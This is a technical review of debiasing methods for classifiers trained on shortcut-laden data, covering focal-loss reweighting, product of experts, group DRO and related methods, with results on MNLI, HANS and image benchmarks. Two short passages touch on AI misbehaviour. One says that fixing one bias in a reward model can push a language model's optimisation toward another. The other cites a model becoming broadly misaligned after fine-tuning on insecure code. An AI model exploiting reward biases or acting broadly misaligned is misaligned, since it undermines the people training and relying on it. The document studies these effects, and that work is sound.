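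Reliance here is the share of predictions that agree with a shortcut, and 50 per cent means no reliance. Accuracy is measured on test data that contains neither shortcut. Each cell gives the average over five seeds, first for ordinary training and then for reweighting.

| Task | Known shortcut (%) | Hidden shortcut (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 98.6 → 50.1 | 53.4 → 59.0 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
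| Compare two sums | 97.8 → 49.9 | 60.6 → 90.4 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Test sums for divisibility | 97.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 99.5 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90.2 → 48.6 | 75.0 → 99.9 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Logical statements | 84.7 → 49.2 | 63.7 → 90.4 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Pronouns | 92.4 → 47.4 | 72.7 → 100.0 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

Reweighting almost eliminated reliance on the known shortcut, but reliance on the hidden one rose in every task and accuracy without shortcuts hardly changed. A test like HANS, aimed only at the known shortcut, would have shown a large improvement. Reliance also shifted to the hidden shortcut with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT.

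A likely explanation is that the known shortcut already fits most of the labels in ordinary training, leaving little loss for the hidden one to reduce. Once reweighting removes the benefit of using the known shortcut, the hidden one becomes the easiest way to lower the loss. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect the optimisation towards another.

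Natural datasets contain more than two shortcuts, and most are weaker than these, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But an evaluator can run the same kind of test on real data by adding a meaningless token that usually matches the label to part of the MNLI training set, hiding it from the bias-only model, and training with and without debiasing. If the debiased model follows the token more often than the other model on test examples where the token is random, the example weights have probably pushed it towards other shortcuts too.

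## When down-weighting fails to help or costs accuracy

Even when a model doesn't switch to another shortcut, debiased focal loss can fail because of the training data, the main model's capacity or label errors. Some loss of in-distribution accuracy is normal. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a regression model's reliance on a shortcut and its in-distribution error, so relying less on the shortcut can raise that error. Shortcuts can also help on a new dataset. Debiasing brought no gain when BERT was transferred from SNLI to MNLI, because MNLI has some of the same artifacts.

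### Too few examples that contradict the shortcut

Example weights can only change the influence of examples already in the training set. Clark and colleagues tested a weight of 1 − p_b, which is debiased focal loss with γ = 1, on three question-answering tasks, and it hardly helped on any of them.

- VQA-CP contains questions about images, divided so that the usual answers differ between training and test. The commonest answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The bias-only model sees only which of 65 types the question belongs to.
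- Adversarial SQuAD is the test with a misleading sentence added to each passage, for which Clark and colleagues built a general and a tailored bias-only model.
- TriviaQA-CP leaves one kind of question out of the training data, either those about people or those about locations, and tests the model on that kind. The bias-only model sees which words in the passage name a person, a place or another entity.

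The table gives accuracy for VQA-CP, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for SQuAD, and the share of exact matches for TriviaQA-CP. The last column shows results for Learned-Mixin with its extra penalty, which Clark and colleagues tuned on the test data, so its lead is probably overstated.

| Test | Ordinary training | Weight 1 − p_b | Product of experts | Learned-Mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
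| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, general bias-only model | 42.5 | 42.7 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, tailored bias-only model | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | 41.2 | 40.1 | 44.4 | 47.8 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 44.4 |

TriviaQA-CP is the clearest case of missing examples. Its training set has no location questions, so the model learns that the answer is never a location, and almost nothing in the data contradicts this. Reweighting the existing examples cannot supply the missing questions. A product of experts can still help, for the same reason as in the Excluder experiment.

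On SQuAD, the weights barely varied. The bias-only model gives every word in a sentence the same score, so even when it is certain of the right 25-word sentence, it gives the correct first word of the answer a probability of only 0.04. The weight is then 0.96, compared with 1 for an example where the model picks the wrong sentence. Reducing 0.96 to 0.01 would take a γ of about 113. Reweighting changed scores on ordinary SQuAD data by at most 0.1 points, which is consistent with this explanation. A product of experts depends on the ratio between the probabilities of different words, which can be large even when all the probabilities are small.

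VQA-CP probably has a similar problem, because its questions have many possible answers. Suppose "white" is correct for 30 per cent of "What color is the" questions, and the bias-only model gives it a probability of 0.3 and every other answer about 0.02. Examples whose answer is "white" then get a weight of 0.70 and the rest get 0.98, which reduces the share of "white" in the training signal only from 30 to 23 per cent. A higher γ would reduce it further, but Clark and colleagues did not try that. The plain product of experts did no better on this task, so nearly equal weights can't be the whole explanation.

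### Useful examples lost

An example that a shortcut predicts correctly may still teach the main model something. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their methods in effect shrink the training set, because the main model has less need to solve examples that the bias-only model gets right. They would prefer a method that made the main model solve those examples without the shortcut.

To find out how often this matters, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, compared the words that a main model and a biased model rely on. The main model was BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. The biased model was either a BERT that received only the hypothesis or claim, or a TinyBERT that received the whole input. They looked only at validation examples that both models classified correctly.

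Their measure removes one word at a time. If f(x)_y is a model's score for the correct label y, the effect of word j is

e_j = f(x)_y − f(x without word j)_y

A large positive value means the model relied on the word. Each model has a list of effects for each example, and the cosine similarity between the two lists measures how alike the models are. It is 1 when the effects are in the same proportions and 0 when the lists are orthogonal.

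Two annotators then checked whether this number matches human judgement. In each of the four settings (two datasets and two biased models), they looked at the word effects for 250 examples, chosen to cover the whole range of similarities, and judged whether the two models had used similar evidence. A randomly chosen example judged similar had a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen example judged different 92.5 to 97.4 per cent of the time. The annotators agreed on 87.5 to 90 per cent of the examples they both labelled.

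Amirkhani and Pilehvar used these judgements to set a threshold, below which they counted the two models as relying on different words.

| Dataset and biased model | Both models correct (% of all examples) | Different words used (% of those) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, hypothesis only | 54.8 | 32.0 |
| MNLI, TinyBERT | 62.0 | 32.4 |
| FEVER, claim only | 63.1 | about a third |
| FEVER, TinyBERT | 66.6 | nearly half |

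In one MNLI example, the hypothesis-only model predicted contradiction mainly because of the word "never". The main model also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. Debiased focal loss would reduce this example's weight even though an ordinary model already seems to compare the two sentences.

The differences were most common in supported claims and least common in refuted ones, and the hypothesis-only model showed the same pattern on MNLI. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest reducing the weights of supported FEVER claims less than the bias-only model alone would imply. This is plausible, since the best-known artifacts are negative words that signal a contradiction. But the smaller reduction would also do less to stop the model from learning any shortcut towards "supports".

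The results don't establish how much down-weighting reduces accuracy. As Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out, a main model that uses different words may just be using a different shortcut. The annotators judged lists of word effects, so their agreement doesn't prove that removing words is a good test of what a model relies on. The comparison with the hypothesis-only model also leaves out the premise's words, so a main model that combines "never" with the premise could count as similar to it, and the true share of useful examples could be higher.

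Most importantly, they did not retrain a model with those examples at full weight. On MNLI, these examples make up about 18 per cent of the validation data, and if the training data are similar, BERT could probably learn the same inferences from the rest. InferSent lacks BERT's pretraining, so down-weighting these examples could reduce its accuracy more.

### Networks that fit every training example

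When the input determines the label, the weights have no effect on the ideal main model, because wrong labels have zero probability under any weighting. The weights can affect only what the model learns first, or which examples it fails to fit if it can't fit them all. A large network trained for long enough can fit them all.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weighting on photographs of cats and dogs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained a convolutional network for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the network predicted the class with the higher weight more often. By the end, for most of the weights they tried, the share of test images it classified as dogs was indistinguishable from the share without weighting.

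The shape of the cross-entropy loss explains why the effect fades. Let s be the correct label's lead in score over the other label. Once s is large, the loss is close to e^(−s), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−s) = e^(−(s + log(1/w)))

A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the example's lead. That matters a great deal when leads are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 100. On data that a network can fit perfectly, further training keeps increasing the leads, so the weight matters less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this process.

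*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as they do when debiased focal loss trains both models together. ("ERM" means ordinary training on the average loss.) For a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, the paper proves that the final model doesn't depend on the weights. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly, so the weights affect only the path to that solution. The proof requires the weights to settle at values above zero, which holds for debiased focal loss as long as p_b settles below 1.

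Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. Regularisation, which penalises large changes to the parameters, makes much difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The theorems assume long training without early stopping, and they cover linear models and very wide networks, which are not much like BERT. But the paper also cites comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods rarely beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

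**Larger models can do worse.** Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers of different sizes, weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency. One task was to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs of CelebA, where gender was the shortcut. Average error fell as the networks grew, but error on the worst group was 25.6 per cent for the smallest network and above 60 per cent for networks large enough to fit every training image.

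They attribute this to the number of examples a model has to memorise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the few examples that break it, while a model that uses the real signal has to memorise every example where that signal is unclear, which can be many more. In simulations, larger models did worse only when most examples fit the shortcut and the shortcut was easier to detect than the real signal. Word overlap in MNLI may meet both conditions. In McCoy and colleagues' counts, 89 per cent of the pairs with full overlap fit the rule, close to the 90 per cent in the main simulation, and overlap is much easier to detect than who did what to whom.

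Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues ran the closest test to debiased focal loss in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), fine-tuning BERT on MNLI. They divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether the pair contained a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. They compared ordinary training with equal weighting of the groups and with group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest current loss.

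| BERT on MNLI | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal weight for each group | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Equal weighting did no better than ordinary training on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. It made each example in the smallest group count about 23 times as much as before, and Sagawa and colleagues think this gave that group too much weight and the others too little. Group DRO can avoid this by adjusting its weights as the main model learns, but debiased focal loss can't because its weights don't depend on the main model's mistakes.

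The gain from group DRO also depended on stopping early. When BERT trained until it classified at least 99 per cent of the training examples correctly, group DRO scored 66.4 per cent on the worst group, compared with 65.7 per cent for ordinary training. When BERT made only a few passes through the training data, group DRO scored 77.7 per cent and ordinary training scored 66.0 per cent. A stronger penalty on large parameters helped the image models but not BERT.

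Most of this evidence comes from much longer training than BERT usually gets. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, and with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas BERT is usually fine-tuned for 3 or 4. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used 3 passes, so their weights still had an effect, as the gains on HANS confirm. Longer training should make those gains smaller, because the weights lose influence and because longer fine-tuning also improves ordinary BERT on HANS, as Bhargava and colleagues found.

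Changing the loss function may keep the weights from losing their influence. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the model, and replaces the exponential tail of cross-entropy with a polynomial one, such as 1/s, where s is the lead. A weight of 0.01 then has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the lead by 100, however large the lead is. On images, training with the weighted polynomial loss gave up to 9 points higher accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. In the paper's theory for linear models, raising the standard weights to the third power gave the best results. Debiased focal loss similarly raises 1 − p_b to the power γ. The proofs cover only linear models, and the paper did not test language inference.

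Another remedy is to remove examples instead of weighting them, which changes what the network has to fit. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, keeping 3.4 per cent of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, lower than any network they trained with weights. Developers could adapt this to debiased focal loss by keeping each example with a probability equal to its weight. In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, this would keep about 230, including 90 of the 100 that contradict the artifact. However, any useful examples it removed would be permanently lost to training.

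A third option is to limit what the weighted loss can change. *Bias In, Bias Out?* keeps the trained network's parameters frozen, so training can't adjust them to memorise the rare examples.

Recent work confirms that shortcuts still affect the fine-tuning of language models but offers little evidence on whether down-weighting would help. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-learning methods on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and document question answering. Raising the share of training examples with a shortcut from 10 to 90 per cent often, but not always, made the models worse, and no method was best on every task.

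*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses cases such as a model that becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its method is meant to stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on an unwanted factor, without deleting that factor from the model. Reweighting examples would probably help little here, because if all the code in the training set is insecure, no example contradicts the pattern. TriviaQA-CP has the same problem.

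### Mislabelled examples

A wrong label usually conflicts with the artifact, so the bias-only model gives it a low probability and debiased focal loss gives the example a high weight. Suppose 1,000 training hypotheses contain "not", of which 900 are true contradictions and the rest are split evenly between neutral and entailment. If annotators mislabel 5 per cent of each class at random, 855 of the contradictions have the right label and 45 have a wrong one.

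A calibrated bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of about 0.86 and the other labels 0.07 each. With γ = 2, the 855 correctly labelled contradictions get a weight of 0.02 each, or 17 in total, while the 45 mislabelled ones get 0.86 each, or 39 in total. Most of the training signal from real contradictions therefore comes from wrong labels.

The table repeats the calculation for artifacts of different strengths. The last two columns give the probability that the ideal main model assigns to contradiction when the two sentences clearly contradict each other. After ordinary training, this probability would be 95 per cent.

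| Real contradictions among hypotheses with "not" (%) | Wrong labels' share of weight, γ = 1 (%) | Wrong labels' share of weight, γ = 2 (%) | Ideal model, γ = 1 (%) | Ideal model, γ = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11 | 16 | 83 | 57 |
| 90 | 17 | 29 | 74 | 31 |
| 95 | 26 | 46 | 66 | 16 |

With the two stronger artifacts and γ = 2, the ideal model would misclassify even clear contradictions, and an overconfident bias-only model would make this worse. Inverse weighting has no upper limit on a single example's weight. With the 90 per cent artifact, however, it would give wrong labels 22 per cent of the weight, compared with 29 per cent for debiased focal loss at γ = 2, because it leaves more weight on the correctly labelled contradictions.

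In practice the damage should be smaller, because BERT also learns about contradiction from hypotheses without "not". A network that trains for long enough may memorise the wrong labels instead, and the weights then no longer matter. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 per cent of the labels on their cat and dog images and again found that the weights had little effect by the end of training. Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with more than 5 per cent of the labels in every dataset they checked, so that error rate is not extreme.

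No published experiment seems to have measured how label noise affects debiased focal loss, but related methods for images are very sensitive to it. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped training labels in Waterbirds and measured accuracy on the worst group. The methods they compared included AFR, which retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, and KNN-RAD, which first tries to correct the labels using those of similar examples.

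| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | No added noise | 10% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 |
| Optimal transport weights | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 |

Label noise does so much harm here because the rarest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. If at least half of the other images show landbirds on land, flipping 10 per cent of the labels would mislabel more than 200 of those as waterbirds on land. A method that raises the group's weight would then train mostly on errors.

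The last row of the table shows Jo and colleagues' own method. It compares each training image with correctly labelled validation images from the rare groups and gives a high weight only to training images that resemble them. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" doesn't look like the real waterbirds on land, so its weight stays low. The method requires a validation set with clean labels and known groups, which a developer using debiased focal loss may not have.

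Without such a set, a developer can read a sample of the highest-weighted examples before training the main model. In the case with 900 real contradictions, a third of the hypotheses labelled neutral or entailment have the wrong label, so a sample of 100 would reveal the problem. The developer could then correct those labels or lower γ.

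## Training without naming the artifact in advance

Researchers who don't know what the artifact is can't choose which part of the input to hide from the bias-only model. They usually replace it with a weak model that takes the whole input but has too little training data or too few parameters to learn the task properly. This works only if shortcuts are easier to learn than the task.

### Less data or a smaller model

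Training should often pick up shortcuts first. The link between "not" and contradiction, for example, depends on a single word and changes the parameters in much the same way in thousands of examples. Working out who did what to whom requires a combination of features that varies from sentence to sentence, so a small network may never get beyond the shortcut.

Utama and colleagues checked this on MNLI by adding a digit that stands for a label to 30 per cent of the training hypotheses. The digit matched the correct label in 60 to 90 per cent of those cases. Within 10,000 training steps, BERT scored about 100 per cent on test examples with the right digit and close to zero on those with a wrong digit.

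A copy of BERT saved early in training could therefore serve as the weak model, but its probabilities were mostly around 0.4, barely above chance. Instead, they fine-tuned a separate BERT on 2,000 random MNLI examples for three passes. They chose these settings so that the model correctly classified 60 to 70 per cent of the training examples it had not seen, with confidence above 0.9 on more than 90 per cent of them. Choosing the settings this way requires no out-of-distribution data, and memorisation can't distort the weights of examples outside the 2,000.

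The resulting weak model is badly overconfident. When each example is weighted by 1 − p_b, most examples the weak model gets right receive weights below 0.1, and most it gets wrong receive weights above 0.9. The main model therefore trains mostly on the weak model's mistakes.

*Learning from others' mistakes* limits the size of the weak model instead. TinyBERT, with 4.4 million parameters, trained on all of MNLI and reached 67 per cent accuracy. On HANS it scored 99.8 per cent on the entailed examples and 0.4 per cent on the others, so it followed the overlap rule almost perfectly. The researchers also sorted 1,000 of its most confident mistakes on the training data by hand. In 46 per cent it predicted contradiction, nearly always for a hypothesis with a negation. In 51 per cent it predicted entailment, mostly for pairs that shared at least five words. These errors match the two known artifacts,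 though the researchers had not specified either one in training.

The table gives the results of training BERT on MNLI with each weak model. Annealing makes the weak model's probabilities gradually less extreme during training, so the example weights become more equal.

| Weak model and training method | MNLI accuracy, ordinary → debiased (%) | HANS accuracy, ordinary → debiased (%) |
|---|---|---|
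| BERT on 2,000 examples, weight 1 − p_b | 84.5 → 81.4 | 61.5 → 68.6 |
| The same, with annealing | 84.5 → 82.3 | 61.5 → 69.7 |
| BERT on 2,000 examples, product of experts | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| TinyBERT, product of experts | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| TinyBERT, product of experts plus cross-entropy | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 |

The HANS gains are close to those Clark and colleagues got with a hand-designed overlap model, which reached 69.2 per cent. Most of these methods lose 2 to 3 points on MNLI, compared with 0.7 for theirs. A weak model given the full input probably predicts more examples correctly than an overlap model does, including some that require real inference. TinyBERT scored 47 per cent on the hard MNLI subset, so it had learned more than hypothesis wording. Amirkhani and Pilehvar's word comparisons suggest that many of the examples it gets right are still useful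 for training.

A broader weak model may transfer better to other datasets. Utama and colleagues tested this with a third method, which softens the training targets on examples the weak model predicts well. With the 2,000-example model, accuracy on four other inference datasets rose by an average of 1.1 points. With a model aimed only at word overlap, the average rose by about 0.4 points, and accuracy fell on two of the four datasets.

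More recent evidence favours naming the artifact in advance. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a product of experts with hand-made overlap features scored 69.8 per cent on HANS, while the paper's own method, which uses no prior knowledge of the shortcut, scored 62.3 per cent.

The weak model must also be too small to learn much of the task. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports that when a 41-million-parameter BERT replaced TinyBERT as the weak model, the main model scored 97 per cent on the non-entailed HANS examples but 3 per cent on the entailed ones and 28 per cent on MNLI, which is below chance. The larger weak model had learned much of the task, so the main model learned to avoid correct answers. Debiased focal loss would probably fail too, because it would put most of the remaining weight on examples the weak model gets wrong, many of which are mislabelled.

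### Making the weak model more biased

The method of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, called Signal is Harder, limits neither data nor size. It trains a biased and an unbiased image classifier together and uses the loss function to push them apart. The biased classifier minimises the generalised cross-entropy

(1 − p_b^q) / q

where q is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_b^q. With q at 0.7, an example with p_b at 0.9 keeps 93 per cent of its gradient, while one with p_b at 0.1 keeps only 20 per cent. Whatever the classifier learns first is therefore reinforced, and examples that contradict it have little influence.

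The unbiased classifier uses the debiased focal loss weight with q in place of γ, which reverses those two percentages. As in joint training with debiased focal loss, the weighted loss does not update the biased classifier.

One experiment tested the focal-type weight itself by replacing it with the weight from Learning from Failure, which depends on both classifiers' losses. The focal-type weight gave higher accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons across two image datasets.

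Each classifier has its own encoder, and a decoder reconstructs the image from both encodings. To help identify an artifact that nobody has named, a developer can alter the biased encoding until the biased classifier's prediction changes, then see what changed in the reconstructed image. For coloured digits, the colour usually changed, though sometimes the change was too small to see.

### When the task is the easier thing to learn

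How quickly a network learns a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut works and how hard the alternative is. In a coloured-digit experiment in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, a model trained for one pass over the data predicted the colour closely. When 99.7 per cent of the training images fit the colour pattern, using those predictions to debias a network raised its accuracy from 66.1 to 90.4 per cent.

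The assumption becomes less reliable as exceptions become more common. The next table shows the accuracy that Vandenhirtz and colleagues report on unbiased test images. In the photographs, the shortcut is a type of image corruption that usually appears with one class.

| Training images that contradict the shortcut | Digits, ordinary (%) | Digits, debiased (%) | Photographs, ordinary (%) | Photographs, debiased (%) |
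|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.3 | 83.8 | 34.9 | 43.7 |
| 5% | 85.5 | 86.1 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 85.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| 20% | 94.9 | 85.2 | 67.6 | 66.8 |

Debiasing stopped helping with digits when exceptions reached about 5 per cent of the training examples, and did harm beyond that, but it still helped with photographs at 10 per cent. Digits are much easier to recognise than objects in photographs, so a network needs fewer exceptions before the real signal becomes the easier one to learn. By the same reasoning, word overlap in MNLI should be safe to treat as the easier signal despite its exceptions, because syntax is harder to learn. Researchers can't check this for an artifact they haven't identified.

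### Focal loss with no auxiliary model

The simplest option is to drop the auxiliary model and use ordinary focal loss, where the main model's own confidence sets each example's weight. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022) tested this on language inference and described it as an ablation of debiased focal loss. The table shows their averages over five runs of BERT trained on MNLI.

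| γ | MNLI (%) | MNLI hard (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 99.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 98.6 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 74.4 | 92.0 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 73.5 | 19.8 | 92.7 |

Overall HANS accuracy peaked at 59.5 per cent with γ = 5, up from 52.2 per cent with cross-entropy. But accuracy on the hard subset fell steadily, and at γ = 10 the model labelled nearly every HANS pair non-entailment. The overall gain looks like a change in decision threshold, because d′, a signal-detection measure of how well the model separates the two classes, fell from 0.89 to 0.62 on the same-word examples between γ = 0 and γ = 5.

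Most of the gain also disappeared when the models trained past the point of lowest validation loss, where the earlier runs had stopped. Without early stopping, cross-entropy reached 64.8 per cent on HANS and the best focal loss reached 65.2 per cent, even though Rajič and colleagues chose γ using HANS itself. Debiased focal loss gained 7.4 points over cross-entropy in experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, so the bias-only model appears to account for nearly all of the benefit.

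Rajič and colleagues also added 1,000 HANS training examples to MNLI. Cross-entropy then reached 94.2 per cent on HANS, while focal loss with γ = 5 reached only 67.6 per cent. The added examples closely resemble the test examples, so this result overstates the general benefit of adding examples. Still, a developer who can write examples that contradict a shortcut should probably add them to the training set before trying a new loss.

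### Predicting success instead of the label

Orgad and Belinkov designed BLIND for social biases, where the shortcut is a demographic attribute such as gender. Its auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer, predicts whether the main model will get each example right instead of predicting the label. The loss on each example is

−(1 − p_s)^γ log p_m

where p_s is the probability the auxiliary classifier gave to what actually happened, success or failure. An example loses weight whenever the classifier predicts the outcome well, including when it correctly predicts a failure. The reasoning is that if a simple classifier can foresee the outcome without knowing the task, the main model is probably relying on a simple feature. An example that is easy for legitimate reasons would look the same.

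When demographic labels exist, the auxiliary classifier can predict the demographic attribute instead, and p_s becomes the probability it assigns to the correct group. Training then down-weights texts that reveal the writer's or subject's group.

They tested both versions on two tasks. The first was to classify 100,000 tweets as happy or sad, with dialect as a proxy for race. In the training data, 70 per cent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 70 per cent of the sad ones in mainstream US English. The second was to predict people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies, with gender as the attribute. They balanced the test sets so that every label had the same mix of groups.

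Their fairness measures include:

- **True-positive gap.** For each label, this is the difference between the groups in the share of its examples that the model gets right. The gaps are combined as a root mean square, √((1/K) Σ gap_y²), over the K labels.
- **Gap correlation.** This is the correlation between an occupation's gap and the share of women in that occupation in the training data.
- **Independence.** This measures how far the distribution of predictions within each group differs from the overall distribution.
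- **Sufficiency.** Among examples with the same prediction, this measures how far the distribution of correct labels differs by group.

Zero is ideal for all of them. The table gives averages over five runs of BERT. The last column is a control in which the auxiliary classifier was trained on random labels.

| | Ordinary | Predicting the attribute | Predicting success | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
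| Tweets, accuracy (%) | 77.9 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Tweets, true-positive gap | 0.267 | 0.124 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| Tweets, independence | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| Tweets, sufficiency | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Biographies, accuracy (%) | 86.4 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 86.4 |
| Biographies, true-positive gap | 0.136 | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.140 |
| Biographies, gap correlation | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
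| Biographies, sufficiency | 1.56 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

Predicting the attribute worked well, especially on tweets, where it more than halved the true-positive gap and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Predicting success helped much less. On tweets, a control with random labels produced about half the same reduction in the gap. Orgad and Belinkov report that the success version differs significantly from ordinary training and the control does not, but they don't compare the two directly. The results on biographies are more convincing because the control barely changed the gap correlation or sufficiency.

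It is unclear how much the success predictor contributes. On tweets it was right 76 per cent of the time, but the main model's accuracy was also 76 per cent, so always predicting "success" would have done as well. On biographies it was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for always predicting "success". The predictor's calibration error was only 0.03, but a constant guess can also be well calibrated.

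If the predictor gave every example a 0.8 chance of success and γ were 2, examples the main model got right would have a weight of 0.04 and those it got wrong 0.64. BLIND would then emphasise the main model's current errors, much as ordinary focal loss does. The predictor may still rank examples usefully, but the random-label control can't show whether it does, because random labels should make the weights nearly equal. A comparison with ordinary focal loss would be more informative.

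The closest reported comparison is with Just Train Twice, which trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. It cut the true-positive gap on tweets further than BLIND did, to 0.194, but did worse than BLIND on biographies, with a sufficiency of 1.42. It had the advantage of using demographic labels to choose its settings.

Increasing γ in BLIND also made race and gender harder to extract from the encoder. Mendelson and Belinkov had found the opposite when they probed for annotation artifacts. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that the difference may come from the auxiliary model, which used the biased features explicitly in the earlier work.

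### A comparison on speech

Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) independently tested BLIND and Signal is Harder in *EMO-Debias*, which compared 13 methods for reducing gender bias in recognising emotion from speech. They used podcast recordings and acted clips from CREMA-D. For each emotion, one gender supplied 20 times as many training clips as the other. They trained small classifiers on the outputs of two frozen speech encoders, WavLM and XLSR. The table gives the true-positive gap between men and women.

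| Method | Podcasts, WavLM | CREMA-D, WavLM | Podcasts, XLSR | CREMA-D, XLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| BLIND, predicting success | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| BLIND, predicting gender | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Signal is Harder | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Weights from gender frequencies | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that BLIND without gender labels performs almost identically to ordinary training. That is true of the podcasts, but on CREMA-D BLIND narrowed the gap by 0.04 to 0.05, though with XLSR it also lowered the average F1 score across emotions from 0.68 to 0.62. They rate Signal is Harder among the best trade-offs without labels, mainly because it preserved recognition performance. It reduced the true-positive gap only slightly, and on CREMA-D with XLSR the gap grew.

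This was a demanding test for BLIND because they fixed γ at 0.7, while Orgad and Belinkov searched values from 1 to 16, and because a frozen encoder can't learn to represent the speech differently. The clearest result is that weighting examples by how common each gender was did far better than any method in the table that lacked gender labels, which makes it a sensible first choice for a developer who has them.

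### Newer ways to find the shortcut

A single weak model gives each example one probability, which may mainly reflect the easiest shortcut. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks examples by the order in which a network learns them. Suppose most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass in daylight and most camels in a desert at night. The network first learns the background. Once its probability for an example's correct label passes a threshold, Sebra records the example's rank and removes it from training. After the examples that the network can classify by background are removed, it learns the lighting, and then the animals.

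During the ranking, each remaining example has a weight of p^(1/β), where p is the network's probability for the correct label and β is a constant, so the examples closest to being learned count most. A second network then trains on all the data with an added loss that depends on the ranks. Within a class, this loss pulls together the encodings of early- and late-learned examples and pushes apart the encodings of examples with the same rank, which probably share a shortcut.

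On car images with two planted shortcuts, Sebra's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true order, compared with only 0.12 for a ranking based on when an ordinary network learned each example. Sebra's worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 33.2 for ordinary training and 75.7 for group DRO, which uses group labels. On MNLI the gain was smaller, from 66.8 to 72.3 per cent. Like the methods it was compared with, Sebra still used a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. It also assumes that examples learned late contain fewer shortcuts, but some may be learned late because they are mislabelled.

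Other recent work looks for the shortcut after ordinary training. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches a frozen image model for biased concepts without bias labels. *UNMASK* does something similar for text and produces readable rules. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short code, such as a test for the word "never". The method keeps patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then edits examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

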